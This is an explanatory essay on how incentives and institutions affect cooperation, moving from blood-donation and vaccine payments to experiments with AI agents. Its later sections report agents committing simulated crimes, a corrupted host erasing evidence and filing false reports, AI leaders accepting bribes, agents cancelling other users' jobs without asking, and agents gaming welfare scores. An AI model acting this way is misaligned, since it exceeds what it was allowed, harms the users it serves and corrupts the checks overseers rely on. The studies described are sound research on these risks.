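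Some later experiments supported Richard Titmuss's argument that paying blood donors can reduce donations. In 2008 Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 262 Swedish students to take the health examination required of new blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, but only 30% did when offered about $7. When they could pass the $7 on to a charity, 53% agreed. Payment had no clear effect on men.

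Field trials with real donations mostly contradict Titmuss. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim worked with the American Red Cross to offer gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 to some of nearly 100,000 past donors in Ohio. People offered a card were more likely to give blood, and cards worth more had larger effects. In 2013 the same economists reviewed the field evidence and found that 18 of 19 rewards had increased donations. Many of these rewards were gifts or vouchers rather than cash, which may make a difference.

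However, counting donations only where rewards are offered exaggerates the benefit. In Ohio, some donors had switched from nearby blood drives without rewards, and donations dipped briefly after the offer ended. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* reports more generally that incentives often increase the good deeds they target, but that some of the extra effort may come at the expense of other useful activities.

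### How common is crowding out?

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 economic experiments with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries. Incentives often weakened people's other reasons to cooperate, an effect called crowding out, but in 31% of the studies they strengthened them. The review's results can't be used to estimate how often either happens in ordinary life. Its experiments are about sharing and social dilemmas, where goodwill matters and incentives can crowd it out, so they provide little evidence about how incentives affect shopping or hotel cleaning.

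More recent evidence suggests that crowding out is a risk but not the usual result. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers and other resource users made 44,540 conservation decisions. Payments increased conservation and, on average, did not leave people less willing to conserve after the payments ended. In 2021 Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of more than 8,000 people in which an offer of about $24 raised Covid vaccination by 4 percentage points.

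But averages can hide people who react badly. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) describes an experiment with 513 vaccine-hesitant American adults. One in seven was willing to have a Covid vaccine without payment but declined when asked to consider a payment. Mentioning the money also reduced the share who thought the vaccine was safe by 9 percentage points, which fits the idea that people see a reward as a sign of something unpleasant. These were survey answers, so the Swedish trial is better evidence of what people do. Payments may persuade people who have not got around to vaccination but deter people who distrust it.

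Small payments for charity work have the weakest record. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, Israeli teenagers collected donations for charity. The researchers promised some of them a bonus worth 1% of what they collected and others 10%, both paid by the researchers from separate funds. The 1% group raised about a third less than the unpaid group. The 10% group raised more than the 1% group, but still less than the unpaid one. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) reports a similar experiment in which students again collected less with a small payment than with none, and collected the most with a non-monetary reward.

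### When incentives add to goodwill

Incentives can do little harm where there is little goodwill to displace. Before New York City began charging drivers, most of them did not avoid Manhattan out of concern for others, so there was no strong sense of duty for the charge to weaken.

Incentives such as fines on free-riders can also protect goodwill by reassuring cooperators that others will contribute. At Hokkaido University in Japan, students gave more in a public-goods game when they knew that free-riders among the other players would be punished, even though they faced no punishment themselves. Like the villagers Ostrom described, many people are willing to cooperate as long as others do too.

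In 2002 Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by 94% within two weeks. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes contrast this with the day-care fine in Haifa. The Irish government first ran a large publicity campaign, so people knew the tax was meant to reduce litter and waste. Shoppers also had to ask for a bag in front of others. The Haifa parents got no such explanation and could tell themselves that traffic had made them late.

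An incentive can also backfire when people see it as an insult. In 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year and threatened to cut the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The number of firefighters who called in sick over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold, and the department cancelled the firefighters' holiday bonuses. The following year firefighters took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Some were probably angry, and others may have begun to see the 15 days as an entitlement, much as Haifa parents may have seen the day-care fine as a price.

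### Rewarding what can be measured

An incentive can also fail when goodwill plays no part, because it is usually based on something the designer can count. In 1991 Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom studied people who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which can be measured.

Suppose a village hires someone for 10 hours a week to restore a forest. Each hour of planting adds 10 seedlings, and each hour of watering keeps a tenth of the seedlings alive. The worker does not mind which task they do, so on a fixed wage they are happy to split their time equally.

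| Hours planting | Hours watering | Seedlings planted | Trees that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The village then adds a bonus for each seedling planted. With a bonus of any size, the worker now earns the most by planting for all 10 hours. The number of seedlings doubles, and they all die. A larger bonus would not help, because the problem is what the village pays for.

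The village could pay for each tree that is alive after a year, if someone can count them and the worker can afford to wait. Otherwise a fixed wage may be better than any bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested putting the measurable tasks in one job and the others in another. One person could then earn a bonus for planting while someone else waters the seedlings for a fixed wage, so the bonus would not draw effort away from watering.

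A trial in Kenya shows the same problem. In the late 1990s, half of 100 rural primary schools could win prizes for their teachers, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, if their pupils did well in certain exams. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer found that scores rose in those exams but not in other tests of the same pupils. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they did not come to work more often or set more homework, and the gains did not last after the programme ended. The fishing crews who throw small fish overboard respond to the same kind of incentive.

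### Designing incentives that keep goodwill

An incentive should be large enough to make up for the goodwill it may destroy, and it has to increase with the harm. A Haifa parent who was already ten minutes late paid nothing more for staying away another half hour, whereas the French fine kept rising. Designers usually don't know how strong people's sense of duty is, so they should first try an incentive in a few places and compare them with places that don't have it. Even a trial carries some risk, since lateness in Haifa stayed high after the fine ended.

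The wording should explain whom the behaviour harms. In an experiment by Giulia Vertova and Roberto Galbiati, asking people to contribute a certain amount had more effect when a small payment came with the request, but a larger payment added nothing. How prominently to mention the money depends on the audience, because conspicuous incentives help more with people who have little desire to give, according to *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior*, which includes a fundraising campaign among 22,468 university alumni. Describing the same payment as a loss to avoid instead of a bonus to earn matters much less. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* finds an average improvement of 0.02 standard deviations in field experiments, compared with 0.33 in the laboratory.

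People accept an incentive more readily if they chose it themselves or if whoever imposes it has nothing to gain. A small fine raised giving far more when Swiss students voted for it than when it was imposed on them, and free-riders in public-goods games usually give more after their peers pay to punish them. But people in different societies may interpret the same rule differently. When Iris Bohnet and colleagues let people take revenge on a partner who betrayed their trust, Saudi participants trusted more and American participants trusted less.

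Where the money goes affects what people think an incentive is for. Swedish women who could give their payment to charity were as willing to become blood donors as those offered no payment. In Haifa, the fines went to the owner, and the teachers who stayed late received nothing. At 10 shekels each, the average of 18.5 late pick-ups a week would have brought in about 185 shekels. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came after 4:30pm, so paying someone to stay for half an hour every day would have cost at most 50 shekels a week. The fine was too small to keep parents punctual, but it may have been more than enough to pay for longer opening hours. If the centres had given the money to the teachers, more lateness might have suited everyone.

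## Institutions for AI agents

Goodwill, habit and resentment affect how people respond to a fine, which makes it hard to tell how much the rule itself contributes. AI agents, programs built on large language models that can act on a user's behalf, allow a cleaner test. A researcher can tell each agent to maximise its own points and then have the same agent play under many different rules. Older game-playing programs were usually built for one set of rules, so it was unclear how "the same" program would behave under another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the flexibility of language models to compare several remedies for social dilemmas.

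Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that researchers cannot pay a model and do not know what, if anything, it wants. They also warn that describing a task differently can change a model's behaviour dramatically. Experiments like *CoopEval* therefore show how agents behave when told to pursue their own points. An agent that shops or negotiates for one customer may well have similar instructions.

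### Remedies for a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

If the game is repeated, the players can plan to cooperate until someone defects, and to defect from then on. A player who defects against someone following this plan gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). This exceeds 1 when δ is above one half, so defecting then loses more points on average than it gains.

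Reputation extends this to players who change partners every round but can see each other's records. A defector now risks defection from every future partner, so the threshold is again one half if everyone reads the records and acts on them. But a player who defects to punish a known defector also gets a bad record. To tell punishment from cheating, partners need to know whom that player defected against.

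A mediator is a third party that can play on the players' behalf. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate their moves, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player then never earns less by delegating than by defecting, and earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player delegates too.

Under a contract, a lone defector pays the cooperator an agreed amount. If that amount is more than 1, cooperating is the dominant strategy for anyone who has signed. The payment goes from one player to the other, so the contract is budget-balanced, and nobody pays if both cooperate.

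*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposes that players commit in advance to giving each other a fixed share of whatever they earn. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If the share is x, a player who cooperates loses only 1 − x and receives 2x from the other player. The player gains by cooperating if 2x is greater than 1 − x, so the share must be more than a third. At exactly a third, players are indifferent. In the paper's own example, cooperating gives the other player 3 instead of 2, and the threshold is a quarter.

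The table compares the remedies using a contract payment of 1.5, a shared portion of 40% and an 80% chance of another round. For repetition, it shows total points over an average of five rounds, assuming a cooperator follows the plan and a defector always defects. With a mediator, cooperating means delegating to it.

| Remedy | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
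| None | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Repetition (total) | 10 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Mediator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contract | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reward sharing | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

Repetition again produces an assurance game. The contract and reward sharing make cooperation dominant, but only if both players have agreed to them and somebody can enforce the agreement.

Reward sharing becomes more demanding in larger groups. In the running example, a token costs its giver 0.6 and earns the other three players 1.2 in total. If each player keeps a share s of their earnings and splits the rest equally among the others, giving a token pays only if 0.4(1 − s) is greater than 0.6s. Players must therefore keep less than 40% of their earnings, a limit equal to the marginal per-capita return. The shared earnings must include the tokens that players held back. Holmström's business partners could not use this remedy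 because nobody could see what each partner had kept.

Players can need to share less of their earnings to restore cooperation if they share with the right people. Willis and colleagues describe a game in which each of three players can help only one neighbour. Players must hand over two-fifths of their earnings if they share equally with both others, but only a quarter if they share just with the player whose help they need. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the calculation to games with many steps.

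### Six models under the same rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts, but not reward sharing. They used the prisoner's dilemma above, a three-person public-goods game, a game in which two sellers can undercut each other's prices, and one in which a player invests money with another, who may keep the returns. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned step by step before answering. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in all.

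The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, the group voted, and everyone then decided whether to use the winning proposal. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 80%, well above the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, first with all six models equally common and then after 1,000 steps of simulated selection. During selection, models that earned more became more common, as they might if users switched to better-performing agents.

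| Rule | Share of possible gain | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing a partner's past moves | 32% | – |
| Reputation, also showing earlier partners' records | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 99.9% |

Without a remedy, selection eliminated the more cooperative models, mainly GPT-4o, while with a remedy it eliminated models that played badly. No model learned during selection, so the last column shows the effect of weaker models disappearing, not of models improving.

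### Why the theorem did not predict the results

Tewolde and colleagues proved that every remedy they tested lets rational players sustain cooperation. If some outcome is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, players can reach it in equilibrium with a mediator or a contract, or with repetition if another round is likely enough. They can also reach it with reputation if the records include earlier partners, and a slightly weaker result covers the simpler records. In each proof, players follow a plan until someone departs from it and then return to the old equilibrium, so nobody gains by departing.

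The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but universal defection is also an equilibrium. To cooperate, agents have to expect each other to follow the same plan, and then follow it themselves. This is easiest with contracts, because a well-designed contract makes cooperation the best choice whatever the others do. About 94% of the contracts that agents proposed for the public-goods game did this, and because agents voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which lowered the average for mediation. In some games, GPT-4o identified the dominant choice in its written reasoning and then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

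Reputation failed for another reason. The agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, so a good record brought no benefit. Showing more of the past slightly reduced cooperation, perhaps because the models handled long histories badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

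The average for contracts also conceals differences between models. The version of Gemini that did not reason first earned 114% of the gain it would have had from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56%. A contract can move points between players as well as create them, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". The comparison also deducted nothing from payoffs for running a mediator or enforcing a contract. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes such comparisons in general for this omission.

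Companies have since released much stronger models, so the percentages are out of date. Later tests give some support to the advantage of contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) had agents move across a board and bargain over the resources they needed. The agents did better with contracts than with ordinary trading, especially if a computer program could carry out the terms. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) put 18 agents in a marketplace, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that heard complaints.

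### Refusing crimes and punishing them

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared prevention with punishment in a simulated town where ten AI agents could work, talk, vote, steal, punch, intimidate each other and burn down buildings. The simulation is based on an earlier one by the company Emergence AI, in which a town of Grok agents lost all ten inhabitants within four days. The new experiments also used only a Grok model, chosen as the hardest case.

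In the towns with prevention, software checked every action and refused the crimes. It refused 341 attempts in 18 runs, and no crime took place. This follows from the design, since a refused action has no effect, but prevention works only for harms the designer has listed. In one run that allowed a limited number of crimes of each type, agents that used up the allowance for intimidation switched to punching.

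In the towns with punishment, victims and witnesses could report crimes. Half of these towns upheld reports as often as police in New South Wales solve similar crimes. The others used a signed record of every action, which could prove any reported crime. Once agents could file reports from anywhere, the towns with records had 118 crimes in five runs, compared with 154 in the towns without them.

The punishment was too weak by Becker's reasoning. Intimidating someone gained offenders 80 points of influence and a proven report lost them 210, so the authority had to punish more than 38% of offences to deter them. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the authority would have punished too few even if every report had been proven. Offenders also attacked some of the agents who reported them.

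One agent committed 233 of the 272 crimes and usually offended again within an hour of game time after a sanction. It had been instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", so its behavior is weak evidence about how most agents respond to punishment. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes without the signed record and 11 with it. They knew from their instructions that the record made proof certain, so either the proof or the announcement could explain the difference.

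The last experiment split the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the town's central computer. While the host was honest, no crime took place. The researchers then programmed the host to let its own agents commit crimes, erase the evidence and file false reports.

| | Crimes by the host's agents | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating host runs the town | 71 | 55 of 55 |
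| All organisations check a shared record | 0 | 0 of 55 |

With the shared record, an action took effect only if the other two organisations approved it. An organisation could not judge its own agents, and Valencia's water court has a similar rule. The agents did little about the cheating. They kept filing complaints that the host ignored, and none proposed expelling an agent of the host's organisation.

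Hyland-Wood and Ewin designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three researchers designed the rules that run on it, so they had an interest in the protocol's success. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, but each condition had only three to five runs, and the runs differed greatly from one another. The agents also had no way to attack the protocol.

### Bribing an AI leader

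An enforcer that starts out honest may become corrupt if other agents can bribe it. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, adapted the bribery game that Muthukrishna and colleagues had used with people. In each of 15 rounds, five agents received 10 points each and could put them into a common pot. One agent, the leader, could fine the others. In some games, members could also offer the leader points. In others, the researchers replaced one member with a program that never contributed and offered the leader 1 point every round.

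The researchers ran 4,320 games with GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 in all the other roles. Each token contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 to its giver, so a group would earn 50 points a round if nobody contributed and 125 on average if everybody contributed everything. The researchers told some leaders only to maximise their own earnings, and others to put the group's earnings first.

| Group earnings per round | No payments | Payments allowed | Payments and planted free-rider | Same, with public records |
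|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, leader maximises own earnings | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT, leader puts group first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude, leader maximises own earnings | 83.3 | 73.7 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude, leader puts group first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

GPT leaders maximising their own earnings fined free-riders who offered them nothing 7.7 points on average, and those who offered a payment 1.8. Contributing all 10 points cost a member 5 in the average game, so the fine of 7.7 was large enough to deter free-riding, but a member could avoid most of it with a small bribe. Leaders told to put the group first were also more lenient toward members who paid.

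Claude agents rarely offered bribes, so their losses came mainly from badly judged fines. The leaders who maximised their own earnings fined more once payments were possible, but members contributed less. Telling Claude leaders to put the group first did not help. Their groups earned less than those of the self-interested leaders, even when nobody could make payments.

Publishing each round's contributions, offers and fines significantly reduced group earnings in five of the six combinations of model and leader when the group included a planted free-rider. GPT members could see that others paid the leader and escaped fines, and they offered far more themselves, although publication might have been expected to discourage bribery. Without the free-rider, publication had mixed effects, including a 9% rise in earnings in groups led by a Claude agent that put the group first. Like the students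 who saw a fine voted down, agents who see others free-ride have reason to expect less cooperation. The study tested only one form of publication, in which members saw both what their peers did and how the leader responded.

Agents can also turn enforcement against their competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement schemes without being trained or told to. Schemes designed with such agents in mind resisted this exploitation in three simulated environments, at a similar or lower cost.

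### One agent for everyone

Some dilemmas disappear if a single agent acts for the whole group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared such a coordinator with teams in which each agent served a different user. The agents shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, as the percentage of urgent patients scheduled.

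| Task | Separate agents that can talk | One coordinator | Separate agents with the most effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not 16 |
| Merging code | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 95% |

In the budget task, many agents did nothing. Among teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% with four users to 10% with sixteen. Olson's large groups had a similar problem, but here each agent had a user whose work depended on it. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, several times per run. This tended to happen in higher-scoring runs, so the group's total does not fully reflect how users fared.

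Adding an agent to direct the others helped with the budget, and a clear order of priority helped with the code. In the clinic, the researchers told agents to give urgent patients same-day appointments, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Each fix supplied a decision or procedure that the separate agents had lacked. The agents needed no extra payment because they could already do the work.

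Group orders and bookings had a simpler fault, in that agents often completed the order before reading another user's message. When the researchers reran failed orders, Claude Opus 5 respected the user's request 46% of the time. A rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%, and raised Sonnet 5's rate from 30% to 62%. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference.

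The coordinator had every request from the start, which a real group may not allow. Its users also need to trust whoever runs it, as the organisations in the simulated town had to trust their host. A rule such as the checkout block requires less trust and lets each user keep their own agent.

### Rules that an AI system designs

AI systems can also look for rules that people will cooperate under. In 2020 Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained a system to set income taxes in a simulated economy whose inhabitants learned to respond to them. When people recruited online played a simplified version, the system's tax achieved about the same balance between equality and output as a standard formula from economics.

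In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues applied the idea to a game in which four people with unequal amounts of money could contribute to a pot. The pot grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among them. If one player has 10 coins and gives 5, and the other three have 2 coins each and give everything, the pot pays out 17.6 coins.

| Rule for dividing the pot | Richer player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
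|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins given | 13 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins given | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Paying players in proportion to the coins they give removes the dilemma, because each player gets back 1.6 coins for every coin given. But it preserves the original inequality, so poorer players may vote against it. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained another system to find the rule that would win the most votes. That rule took account of how much each player could afford to give and returned little to anyone who gave less than about half of their money. Real players preferred it to each of the three rules in the table.

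Learned rules can also change the structure of a dilemma. In 2023 Kevin McKee and colleagues trained a system to recommend which members of a group should be connected in a cooperation game. By the end, 78% of choices were cooperative, compared with 43% in groups whose connections never changed. The system placed defectors in small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, whereas earlier schemes had isolated them.

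Koster and colleagues later trained a system to allocate a shared resource that survived only if people returned part of what they received. The system gave generously when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to people who returned little. It produced a larger surplus for real players than the rules it was compared with. The researchers studied its choices and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, which performed about as well and was more popular.

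### What learned rules leave unsettled

Someone still has to choose a learning system's objective. The 2022 system maximised votes in groups where one player was often richer than the other three, so its objective favoured siding with the majority. A different objective could have produced a different rule. The group's own gain can also be the wrong objective. In the pricing game in *CoopEval*, two sellers cooperate fully by both charging the highest price, and the score does not count the effect on their customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the remedies they tested could support this kind of collusion.

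Training the agents on a shared objective does not avoid the problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a model trained with collective rewards and then tested on tasks outside its training. In one test without punishment, the share of its resources that it contributed to a public good rose to 81% after 100 training steps, fell to 31% by step 150 and ended at about half. In another test, the agents kept more for themselves and their own teams as training went on, while a pool that benefited all eight agents never received more than 1%.

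A rule that performs well is not necessarily legitimate. Players in these experiments could vote and understand the stakes, and they lost little if the rule was bad. A taxpayer cannot easily leave, and may reasonably object to a tax that nobody can explain, even if it raises total income. Koster and colleagues presented their 2022 system as a way of discovering rules for people to consider, not as a government. The popularity of the later, simpler rule suggests that being able to explain an institution is useful as well as fair. A learned rule that an official can write down is also easier to challenge in court or repeal.

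Players who adapt are the hardest problem for a system that learns from simulated people, because the simulations reflect how people behaved under earlier rules. Real people may find a weakness that no simulated person tried, and AI agents can search for one much faster. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* describes research in which agents that received measures of the group's welfare cooperated more, but also found ways to raise the scores without making the group better off. A designer can reduce this risk by letting people or agents try to cheat the rule in a trial and testing it again after they have had time to learn.
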